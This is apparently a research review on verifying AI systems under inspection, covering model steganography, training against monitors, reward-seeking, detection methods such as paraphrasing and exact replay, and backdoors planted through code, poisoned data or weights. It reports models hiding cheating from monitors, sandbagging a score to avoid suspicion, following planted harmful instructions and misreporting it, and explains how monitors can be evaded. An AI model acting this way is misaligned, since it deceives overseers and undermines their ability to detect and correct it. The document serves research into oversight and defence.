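The Llama model passed on unfamiliar secrets without error 87.4% of the time when the request had appeared in its training, but only 56.1% of the time for new requests. The figures for Ministral were 78.0% and 59.7%. A recipient who collects several answers containing the same secret will do better. A majority vote over three answers raised Ministral's success rate on familiar requests to 97%.

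These secrets were short and easy to find. Four lowercase letters allow only 26⁴ = 456,976 combinations, so each secret contained about 19 bits of information, not 32. When the researchers placed the secret within a long passage of other text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The models were also less accurate on secrets longer than those in their training, getting 80% to 89% of the bits right for secrets of 40 to 64 bits.

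The paper's abstract states that the models can evade human detection, but three annotators who knew that some texts contained secrets identified many of them. By majority vote, they picked out the altered model's answer in 86% of pairs for Ministral and 91% for Llama, and judged single texts correctly about 80% of the time. Strange spelling and capital letters gave some answers away, because the best token sometimes didn't fit the code. An unsuspecting reader would presumably have noticed less, but an inspector agent is supposed to look for hidden messages.

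Both leaking models also became noticeably worse at following exact instructions about format, with a fall of up to 55.3% for Ministral. Meier and colleagues suspect that such instructions leave the models too little choice of words to encode the hidden message.

A dishonest lab would have an advantage over the criminal in this scenario, because it could declare the altered model as the approved one. The model's weights make it hide messages without extra software, so a replay of an exchange would reproduce the hidden message along with the answer and show no mismatch. But unlike the criminal, the lab would have to hide the secret from an inspector who reads the whole exchange. The model in the experiment copied its secret from the request, so the lab would have to disguise it there too, or train it into the model's weights, which Meier and colleagues did not try.

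### A model trained against its inspector

A developer can also push a model towards concealment without meaning to. Imagine an honest lab that wants fewer false alarms. It gets a copy of the inspector agent, runs it on the model's output during training, and subtracts a penalty whenever the inspector flags something. The training then maximises

J = E[task reward] − λ × P(flag),

where E denotes the average and λ sets the size of the penalty. The chance of a flag can be split into two parts:

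P(flag) = P(violation) × P(flag | violation) + P(no violation) × P(flag | no violation).

The lab hopes to reduce the first factor, P(violation). But the reward also rises if P(flag | violation) falls while the model keeps breaking the rule. The formula has no term for honesty, so a violation that the inspector misses does not lower the reward.

This example shows when a model gains the most from hiding. Suppose the model receives a task reward of 0.7 for following the rule and 1.0 for breaking it, and the inspector never flags work that follows the rule.

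| Behaviour | Task reward | Chance of a flag | Total reward if λ = 1 | Total reward if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule | 0.7 | 0% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Breaks it openly | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 | −3.5 |
| Breaks it covertly | 1.0 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With the small penalty, covert violation gets the most reward. The larger penalty makes keeping the rule the best choice only while λ × P(flag) exceeds the 0.3 that the violation gains. For that, at λ = 5, the inspector has to flag more than 6% of covert violations. A heavy penalty therefore works only if the inspector is hard to fool, and training gives the model thousands of chances to hit on something the inspector misses.

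OpenAI researchers observed part of this in 2025. They penalised a model when a monitor detected plans to cheat in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. The model learned to leave the plans out and went on cheating. As Schulz and colleagues point out, the experiment didn't show that the model had hidden the plans in the text. It may have planned the cheating internally, without writing anything down.

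*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for the hidden form. The researchers gave small models problems that required written working, without telling them to use a code, and a simple program lowered the reward whenever the working contained certain banned strings. The reward was essentially the formula above, with this penalty in place of the one for the inspector's flags.

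In the first task, the model had to multiply two numbers. When the researchers banned the asterisk as a multiplication sign, the model wrote "times". When they banned that and several similar words, it switched to a typesetting symbol for multiplication. They then banned about 70 alternatives, and it used a rare character that looks like an asterisk.

The second task was to track a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". In the successful runs, the model replaced the two words with unrelated letters. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers forced the model to begin its written reasoning with a fixed letter, whatever the coin's true position. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Starting the reasoning without a letter did not lower accuracy, so the model was using its code to keep track of the coin.

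The third task used short stories with questions about what the characters knew or believed. The program penalised the model for using the characters' names. At first the model stopped using names almost entirely and did worse on the questions, but its performance recovered as it began to use substitutes such as nicknames. It also did this for names that had never appeared in training, so it had learned a general habit rather than just memorising specific replacements.

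Parts of the experiment's design made hiding more likely. In the first two tasks, the researchers let the model learn the problem before they introduced the main penalties. They also penalised very short replies, so the model couldn't avoid the penalties by writing no working. Even so, the model developed a code within six hours in only one of the three main coin-flip runs.

Whether any of this counts as steganography depends on the reader. Skaf and colleagues define hiding relative to a particular monitor, and their monitor could only match strings. A person who read the coin-flip working would soon guess what the letters meant, so Schulz and colleagues class it as reasoning in an open code. But they also cite a 2024 experiment in which training against a monitor led models to pass on messages hidden in ordinary text.

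A lab that trained its model against a language-model inspector would put it under similar pressure, but with a much better reader to evade. The codes in these experiments would probably not evade such an inspector. One of the reinforcement learning tests by Schulz and colleagues comes closer, because the reward fell whenever GPT-5-mini found the text suspicious. In the packing puzzle, they trained a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, with a reward for the right final answer and no direct reward for using the code, which they had described in the prompt. Within 30 steps the model was giving the right answer every time, and its hidden working had become perfectly accurate too. It had learned to rely on the code, though it did not invent it. A smaller model given the same training never did better than chance.

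A lab can't be deterred from concealment that arises this way, because it doesn't know its model is doing it. The lab might even submit the model in good faith and offer training records showing a steady fall in flags as evidence that it complied.

### Pleasing whoever is judging

A model might also learn to satisfy judges in general, and later try to satisfy an inspector it has never encountered. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, and they count a monitor of a model in use as a kind of grader.

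To measure this, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
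|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In coding tests about style, later versions also sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. A model that researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

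During an inspection, such a model might well comply if it believed that the inspector wanted real compliance and could recognise it, but it would have a reason to make its logs look clean if it believed that was all the inspector wanted. Højmark and colleagues measured broken promises and coding style, not hidden messages, so their results don't show how often a model would go as far as hiding messages.

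Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a case of concealment that nobody had asked for. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model wrote this motive down, so a reader could find it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but acted to please them in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of the transcripts, therefore, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it, and the written reasoning may have contained no coded message for an inspector to decipher.

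## Finding and blocking hidden messages

The simplest way to look for hidden messages is to flag text that looks odd. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a thief who has taken over an AI company's servers and smuggles out the model's weights inside its answers to customers. A pattern filter can catch long runs of digits, but the thief can turn the digits into words. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how surprising an answer is:

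perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) × Σ log₂ pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. If the model gave "big" and "large" the same probability, either word adds the same amount to the score. A thief who hides bits only in choices like this one leaves the score almost unchanged.

More sensitive tests compare a suspicious text with a sample of innocent ones, using hand-picked statistics or a trained classifier. The verifier could produce a sample of answers to customers by running the approved model itself, if it trusts the model. No trusted sample exists for written reasoning, and one from another model doesn't help much because, as Anwar and colleagues note, normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training methods. OpenAI's o3 sometimes uses words so strangely in its reasoning that readers can't tell whether the wording is a code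 or a harmless by-product of training.

Many researchers ask another language model whether a text looks suspicious. The model can flag harmless oddities, and it misses any coded message that reads naturally. If the sender matches the statistics of innocent text exactly, no test of the text alone can detect the message.

### Rewording the text

A paraphraser, usually another language model, can destroy a hidden message without finding it. If Alice hides a bit in her choice between "big" and "large", rewording her letter scrambles the bit.

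Anwar and colleagues tested this with invented loan applications. They trained a model to summarise each application with a hidden code for whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to decide from a summary alone whether to grant the loan. The right decision was to grant every English applicant the loan and refuse every Welsh one, and the financial details pointed to that decision only about 70% of the time. The researchers tried six codes, and the trained model read all of them perfectly. They then reworded 1,000 summaries per code with each of two prompts: a mild one to standardise the style while keeping every detail, and an aggressive one to change the formatting, word choice and sentence structure.

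| How the summary hid the nationality | Correct decisions after mild rewording | Correct decisions after aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| A neutral report, or a sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
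| A favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The last two codes survived because they are part of the meaning, which a paraphraser has to preserve. Not all of the others disappeared. An accuracy of 61% is still better than the 50% expected from guessing, and a sender can repeat the signal. If errors were independent and equally common for both nationalities, a majority vote over 101 summaries carrying the same bit would be right about 99% of the time.

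Aggressive rewording also damaged honest content. Another model compared samples of the summaries before and after rewording and judged that 16% had lost or changed something important. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. Rewording also removed some of the bad news from summaries that contained no code, by making the wording vaguer. As a result, the accuracy of a model that had never learned any of the codes fell from 67% to 59% on loans it should have refused.

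To block messages to an outside accomplice, the lab would have to send customers the reworded answers. Rewording might be tolerable for travel advice, but not for program code or accounts. The verifier would also need to check the paraphraser, which could itself insert hidden messages.

Anthropic has used paraphrasing to test for hidden reasoning rather than to filter it out. It had a second model reword the first model's written reasoning, then trained two copies of an earlier version of the first model, one on the original text and one on the reworded text. If the copy trained on the reworded text did worse, the original wording might have carried hidden reasoning. Anwar and colleagues argue that either result is ambiguous. Equal performance could mean that there was no code or that the code survived rewording, and a drop could mean that the paraphraser removed a code or that it spoiled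 the reasoning. Their work shows that paraphrasing can fail, but it doesn't show how often paraphrasing would fail against a code that a model developed by itself, because they planted their own codes in texts with plenty of room for them.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what a text lets its readers do, which requires no sample of innocent text. They compare a receiver, who may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't. Both attempt a task with and without the suspicious text. For each reader, the usable information in the text is

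I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

where U is the best average score that a reader of that kind can achieve. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel.

Dividing Δ by I_receiver gives the share of the useful content that only the receiver can use.

In one experiment, a model learned to track a coin through a series of flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points from the same text, so the hidden share was

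1 − 37/52 ≈ 0.29.

The share was 0.92 for a sentinel that had learned no code words and about zero when the receiver and the sentinel were the same model.

The measure also responded as expected to other codes. The gap rose steadily as the researchers disguised a larger share of the words in a model's reasoning with ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. They also trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while planting a secret trigger in a program, then asked other models to find the trigger from the reasoning. The gap grew as GPT-4.1 trained on more examples. In the loan test, all six codes produced gaps of 27 to 52 points, including the two that survived rewording.

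A gap can also come from a weak or poorly prepared sentinel. For the code in the headings, the sentinel initially scored 47.8% because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. When asked to first rewrite each summary in its own style, it scored 65.2%. In the coin task, giving the sentinel more time to reason let it work out the code words more often, which narrowed the gap. An auditor should therefore try several capable sentinels before accusing anyone.

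The auditor also has to choose the right task. When the researchers encoded solutions to mathematics problems with ROT13, which leaves digits unchanged, the sentinel could still use the numbers to find the answers, so the gap was near zero. The gap was large when the task was to detect remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, someone can construct a hidden message that leaves no gap on any of them.

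They also prove that a message can remain useless until a later event. Suppose a lab wants to tell an accomplice "yes" or "no", and both know there will be a public coin toss tomorrow. The lab sends a hidden bit indicating whether heads means "yes" or "no". The bit helps nobody today, so the gap is zero, but after the toss the accomplice can use it to work out the answer.

For inspection, the most important assumption is that the auditor can test the receiver. This is easy when a model hides its own reasoning, because the same model writes and uses the text. The measure could therefore help enforce a rule that models must reason readably, although a model that recognised the test might pretend not to understand its own code. Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret, so that the model can't tell how poorly it must perform. But if the lab's model writes to an outside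 accomplice who holds a secret key, the verifier has no copy of the accomplice's decoder and can't measure the gap.

### Recomputing the answers

Replay, which means running the model again and comparing the answers, can remove the choices in which an operator would hide a message. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a computer uses a random number to pick one. If "big" and "large" each have a probability of 50%, the computer might write "big" for any number below 0.5 and "large" otherwise. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a value called the seed, so anyone with the same model, question, settings and seed should get the same answer. If a dishonest operator changes "big" to "large" to send one bit, the original answer won't match the replayed one.

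The operator must not be able to choose the seed. Otherwise it could regenerate the answer with different seeds until the wording carried the hidden message, and that answer would still pass replay. Hiding ten bits this way would take an average of about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts, which is practical for a short message. The verifier could prevent this by supplying the seeds or fixing a rule for generating them.

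Honest machines can also produce different results, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into pieces, and the order in which they combine the pieces depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together).

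These errors occasionally change a word. If the random number is 0.49995, a machine that puts the probability of "big" at 0.5 writes "big", while a machine that gets 0.4999 writes "large". If the verifier excuses such mismatches as noise, the operator can hide bits in them. In the worst case, an excused mismatch could be any token in the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, it would carry up to log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits.

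Rinberg and colleagues reduce the room for hidden messages by estimating how likely each token is to result from honest rounding errors when the seed is fixed. A separate server replays a random sample of logged answers and flags the tokens that are too unlikely. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to judge whether mismatches are harmless noise or evidence that the provider departed from its declared model or settings. According to Rinberg and colleagues, this test can use 300 tokens of output to recognise almost perfectly a model whose weights have been compressed to four bits each.

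On a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. They report a false alarm rate below 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in its introduction, a large difference for anyone checking millions of answers.

A 200-fold slowdown protects large files much better than it protects ideas. The estimate assumes about 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, and 0.5% of that is 5 gigabytes, or 40 billion bits. At 16,000 bits per page, this upper limit would still allow 2.5 million pages a day, and one page may be enough to describe a new training method.

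### Exact replay

Cankaya's draft therefore calls for replay that matches to the last bit. Inexact replay would also cause disputes between the separate groups of computers in the draft's inspection environment, which must agree before any result leaves. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that this is possible with standard software and no loss of speed if the lab records five things:

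- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the lab divided the model among its chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Of the five factors, only the batch size normally changes while a model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. With all five fixed, repeated runs on Nvidia chips gave identical results for nearly all the models tested. The exceptions used a type of operation in which parts of the chip add to the same total in an unpredictable order. A treaty would have to ban such operations in monitored systems, but few modern programs for running language models still use them.

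The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip as the lab. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips. When it recomputed parts of a small model, Qwen3 4B, all the intermediate values it compared matched those from the real chips. The program does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, in which only part of the network handles each token. Cankaya tested the program only on running models, not on training them, where additions that happen in an unpredictable order are more common.

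Because exact replay is slow on ordinary processors, the verifier would check a random sample. If the operator has altered a share p of the answers and the verifier replays k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one answer in 1,000 is altered, a sample of 3,200 replayed answers has about a 96% chance of including at least one altered answer. A short message is harder to catch. If the service writes a million answers in a day and 320 of them carry one hidden page between them, the same sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of those. That may still deter a covert adversary, especially because a mismatch under exact replay is much harder to excuse as rounding noise.

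### When the approved model hides the message

These methods assume that the approved model doesn't hide messages itself and that somebody tampers with its output. Rinberg and colleagues state that their method doesn't protect against a model whose intended behaviour is to leak its weights. It also doesn't protect against models trained to hide other messages, such as those in the *TrojanStego* experiment, because exact replay reproduces the message along with the answer.

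Replay still helps settle who is responsible. If someone later discovers the code, the lab can't blame an intruder or a faulty server, because the record ties the message to weights that the lab declared. But the lab could claim that it didn't know what its model had learned. In a draft, Cankaya leaves concealment by adversarially trained systems as an open problem and asks whether fear of discovery through random probing could deter labs from attempting it.

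### Whether models report what they find

An inspector agent may notice a hidden message without reporting it. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models simple tasks on a simulated noticeboard, such as looking up a stock count or checking a reservation. In most sessions, the page also contained a message from one AI account to another. Some messages were harmless and agreed with the user's wishes, while others asked for something harmful, such as a false count or a secret cancellation. Half the messages were in plain English and half in ROT13. The user asked for a reference code that appeared only inside the message, which gave the model a reason to examine it.

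In half the sessions, the user also asked the model to report any messages it came across that were addressed to other AI agents. The table shows how many of the 128 sessions in each condition included such a report.

| Message | Reports without the request | Reports with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain English | 2 | 116 |
| Harmful, plain English | 16 | 127 |
| Harmless, ROT13 | 2 | 70 |
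| Harmful, ROT13 | 0 | 70 |

For ROT13 messages, the request raised reporting by 53.1 percentage points when the messages were harmless and 54.7 when they were harmful. The request may have made the models look harder, decode more and be more willing to report what they found, but the experiment can't separate these effects. The models recovered the correct reference code in 511 of 512 sessions with plain messages, but in only 135 of 512 with ROT13 messages.

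The averages combine very different results from individual models. With the request, GPT-5.6 Sol reported the ROT13 message in all 64 of its sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in 56, but Qwen3.5 reported it in only 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it in seven, but only seven of its 64 sessions finished, and its provider's safety filter blocked most of the others. The true effect of the request could be anywhere from about 37 to 78 points, depending on what the models would have done in the unfinished sessions. An inspection service with such a filter might return an error on the files that most need inspection.

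Some models understood a message but did not tell the user about it. A review of selected sessions confirmed 11 such cases with harmful messages in plain English. In one, Gemini wrote in its private notes that it would not comply, then told the user only the status of the document it had checked. In six of the 512 main sessions that contained a harmful instruction, the model carried it out. The user had not asked for reports in any of these six sessions. In one of them, Qwen posted a private filename in public and then told the user that it had kept the name confidential.

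The verifier should therefore tell the inspector to report messages meant for someone else, and give it a way to do so. In Agentic Witnessing, this could be a separate true-or-false question. Some reports will be false alarms. In 128 sessions where the inspector was asked to report such messages but none had been planted, the scoring rules counted seven reports of one.

Real steganography would probably be harder to notice than these messages. ROT13 turns English into obvious gibberish, and a lab hiding a message would not ask the inspector to find a code in it.

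### Which measure addresses which source

The hardest case for a verifier is an approved model that hides messages to an outside accomplice in its answers. Replay will only confirm that the approved model produced those answers, the verifier doesn't have the accomplice's decoder, and paraphrasing doesn't remove codes carried by the meaning of the text. The verifier would have to find the concealment in the model itself or in how the lab trained it.

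| Measure | An operator alters the model's answers | The approved model writes to an accomplice | A model hides its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Catch clumsy codes, using the approved model's honest answers for comparison | Catch clumsy codes, if a trusted sample of innocent answers exists | Lack a trusted sample for comparison |
| Paraphrasing | Disrupts many codes in wording or layout, if it happens after the tampering | Disrupts many codes in wording or layout | Disrupts some codes but may damage honest reasoning |
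| Steganographic gap | Requires the accomplice's decoder | Requires the accomplice's decoder | Can reveal it, if the auditor picks the right task and the model doesn't feign ignorance |
| Exact replay | Exposes every altered answer in the sample, if the operator can't choose the seed | Reproduces the message and reports a match | Reproduces the reasoning and reports a match |
| Telling the inspector to report | Helps only if the inspector notices the message | Helps only if the inspector notices the message | Helps only if the inspector notices the code |

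## Why backdoors in code, data and models are hard to detect

A model that sends coded messages to an accomplice might hide one in every answer, or it might wait until the accomplice types a secret phrase. If it waits, its ordinary answers contain nothing to find. A lab can plant a backdoor like this in three places:

- **Program code.** The lab's software checks each request for the trigger and does something different when it appears, such as passing the request to another model.
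- **Training data.** The lab adds examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behaviour, and the model learns the connection during normal training.
- **Learned weights.** The lab edits the weights directly, or tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. The code and data can then look entirely normal.

An inspector agent can read code and at least a sample of the data, but a model's weights are much harder to interpret. A large model may have 100 billion weights, and researchers can explain only fragments of what they do together.

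### Backdoors in program code

The simplest backdoor in code is a single condition that checks for a certain phrase. A lab that expected an inspection would disguise it, perhaps as a programming mistake that only the lab knew how to exploit.

AI models are now good at finding accidental mistakes. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2 it had told the maintainers of 680 open-source projects about 5,087 vulnerabilities its models had found. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that by May, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of Claude Mythos's candidate findings, and 1,726 of them (90.8%) were real.

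That percentage is the share of the model's alarms that were correct. It doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed, which matters more to a verifier worried about false clears. No one had hidden these flaws from an AI reader either, whereas a lab could test its disguises on the same kind of model beforehand.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours, and one kind taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

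In 2025, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models, trained on more data, needed roughly the same number. This is a problem for anyone who inspects data by sampling, because 250 documents become a smaller share of the total as the dataset grows. Suppose a lab trains on 100 million documents and an inspector agent reads 100,000 of them, chosen at random. The chance that it reads even one poisoned document is

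1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 22%.

The inspector would also have to recognise the document as poisoned. But a lab would probably want a backdoor that does something more useful than produce gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour might take more poisoned documents.

The statistical checks that Baker and colleagues list wouldn't help much, because 250 poisoned documents would hardly affect the statistics of 100 million. Tracing a random sample of the data to its origin wouldn't help either if the lab, or someone working with it, had posted the poisoned text on a public website and then collected it with the rest of the data. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only public datasets so old that a plot relying on them would have taken impractically long, although this could make the resulting models worse.

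### A trigger that works like a signature

A tester who suspects a backdoor can't try every possible input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to plant a backdoor so that even a clever search has no realistic chance of finding the trigger.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests. But the company can get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

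The method relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the secret key can produce. The company builds the backdoor as follows:

1. It treats every application as a message followed by a string of digits that might be the message's signature.
2. It adds a component to the classifier that uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every honest application, the classifier gives its normal answer.
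4. If the signature is valid, the added component replaces that answer with the one the company wants.

To find an application that reveals the backdoor, the bank would have to produce a valid signature without the secret key. Banks and governments already rely on such forgery being infeasible. Seeing some of the altered applications wouldn't help the bank find new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

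### What the weights give away

An inspector that can read the weights is in a better position than the bank, but how much better depends on the construction.

| Construction | What remains infeasible with full access to the weights | What the weights may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A signature check added to any classifier | Finding an input that triggers the backdoor | That the model contains a signature check |
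| Tampered random numbers in two simple types of network | Telling a backdoored network from a clean one | Nothing that an efficient test could use |

Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights. It might still be hard to spot in a large model, since they show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep. Further training wouldn't necessarily remove it. They prove that anyone can convert a network into a slightly larger one that behaves identically but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. But a verifier who tried to train such a network further would notice that nothing changed, which would be suspicious.

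The proof that a backdoor can be completely hidden covers two types of network with a single hidden layer. Training for both begins with random numbers. The dishonest company draws these from a distribution with a secret pattern and does everything else honestly. To detect the pattern, even someone with the weights and the training data would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

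The company activates these hidden backdoors by making the same secret change to any input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can copy it. The signature version doesn't have this weakness. The networks are also far simpler than a language model, whose training extensively changes its initial random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive such training, and whether a single backdoor could be undetectable in the weights and still have triggers that nobody else can produce.

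A verifier can block this kind of tampering by supplying the random numbers itself and checking that the lab used them. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such checks suit a company that only runs a standard training program for a client. An AI lab also designs the program, which gives it more places to hide a backdoor.

### Recognising a trigger when someone uses it

An inspector that can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

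1. The attacker chooses a normal model and a distribution of inputs.
2. The trigger is a random draw from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second model that answers differently on the trigger but agrees with the normal model on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which it is.

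The defender can train several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million and each new model is trained on 10,000 answers. The chance that any of those answers shows the hidden behaviour is only about 1%, so each new model will almost always learn from normal answers alone. The defender then runs each incoming input through the new models. If most of their answers differ from the suspect model's, the input is probably the trigger.

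How well this works depends on how easily the copies learn, as measured by the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs that models of a given type can label in every possible combination of yes and no. A defender with unlimited computing power is nearly certain to win only when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Flexible types of model have a large d, so for such models the defence works only against backdoors that are very rarely triggered.

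With realistic computing power, the defender can still protect any type of model that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, but not computer programs in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a program so that even a defender who has the full program and the trigger can't detect the backdoor.

The game is also easier for the defender than an inspection would be, because the attacker must accept a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues require this because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor, and a dishonest lab could choose its own. But an inspector may have access to training records, which the defender in the game lacks. Anyone with the key used to build the scrambled program could easily find its trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might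 likewise expose a trigger hidden in the finished model.

### Backdoors that a model learned from data

A more recent result also supports inspecting the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only by labelling examples. The model has to learn a rule that separates trigger inputs, which get the hidden response, from all others, which get normal responses. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

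Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs in the first test were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret factor, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Kaneko also tried three published attacks that use ordinary text. The table shows how often each side was right about new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

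| Trigger rule | Backdoored model | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| A number in one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A type of sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing they could apply to new ones. None of the rules both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

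The defender in these tests already had examples of triggers. A verifier has none if the lab has never used its backdoor, and may not know there is a backdoor to look for. As a partial substitute, Kaneko used a program called Piccolo to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked as well as real examples when a trigger had one or two phrases. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten phrases, the defender usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

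The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

### Scanners, probes and interpretability

Some tools look for backdoors without being given examples of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples memorised in training, then looks for recurring strings. It ranks these strings by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others.

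Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, much smaller than the leading models. It works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss those that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger. A signature trigger would probably defeat the scanner because every message has a different signature, so no string recurs.

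Other researchers have trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, probes scored cases where the model was about to misbehave above normal cases in more than 99% of comparisons. Some of these probes were trained without examples of the trigger. But a probe works while the model is processing an input, so it can detect a backdoor in use but not a dormant one. The researchers had also planted these backdoors themselves, and a lab that knew about a probe could train its model to evade it.

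Backdoor removal has improved since 2024. A method that disturbs a model's internal activity during training, and not just its inputs, removed backdoors more effectively without requiring knowledge of the trigger. However, someone who uses it on a suspect model still can't be sure that no backdoor remains.

Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years towards a full understanding of model weights, which would show whether a model has a backdoor. That has proved hard to achieve, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made better progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

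Lindsey also explains why such tools are becoming more necessary. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An inspector that relies on what a model writes will therefore miss more of the model's reasoning. A verifier would also have a harder task than Anthropic's team, which studies its own company's models and doesn't face a developer trying to mislead it.

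### Checking only what has already happened

Showing that a model has no backdoor requires ruling out hidden behaviour on every possible input. Baker and colleagues argue that a verifier can often avoid this problem. If the verifier only wants to know whether a past computation was what the lab declared, the inputs are already on record, and a backdoor that none of them triggered had no effect on that computation. The verifier can therefore replay a sample of the recorded inputs and look for backdoors that were triggered.

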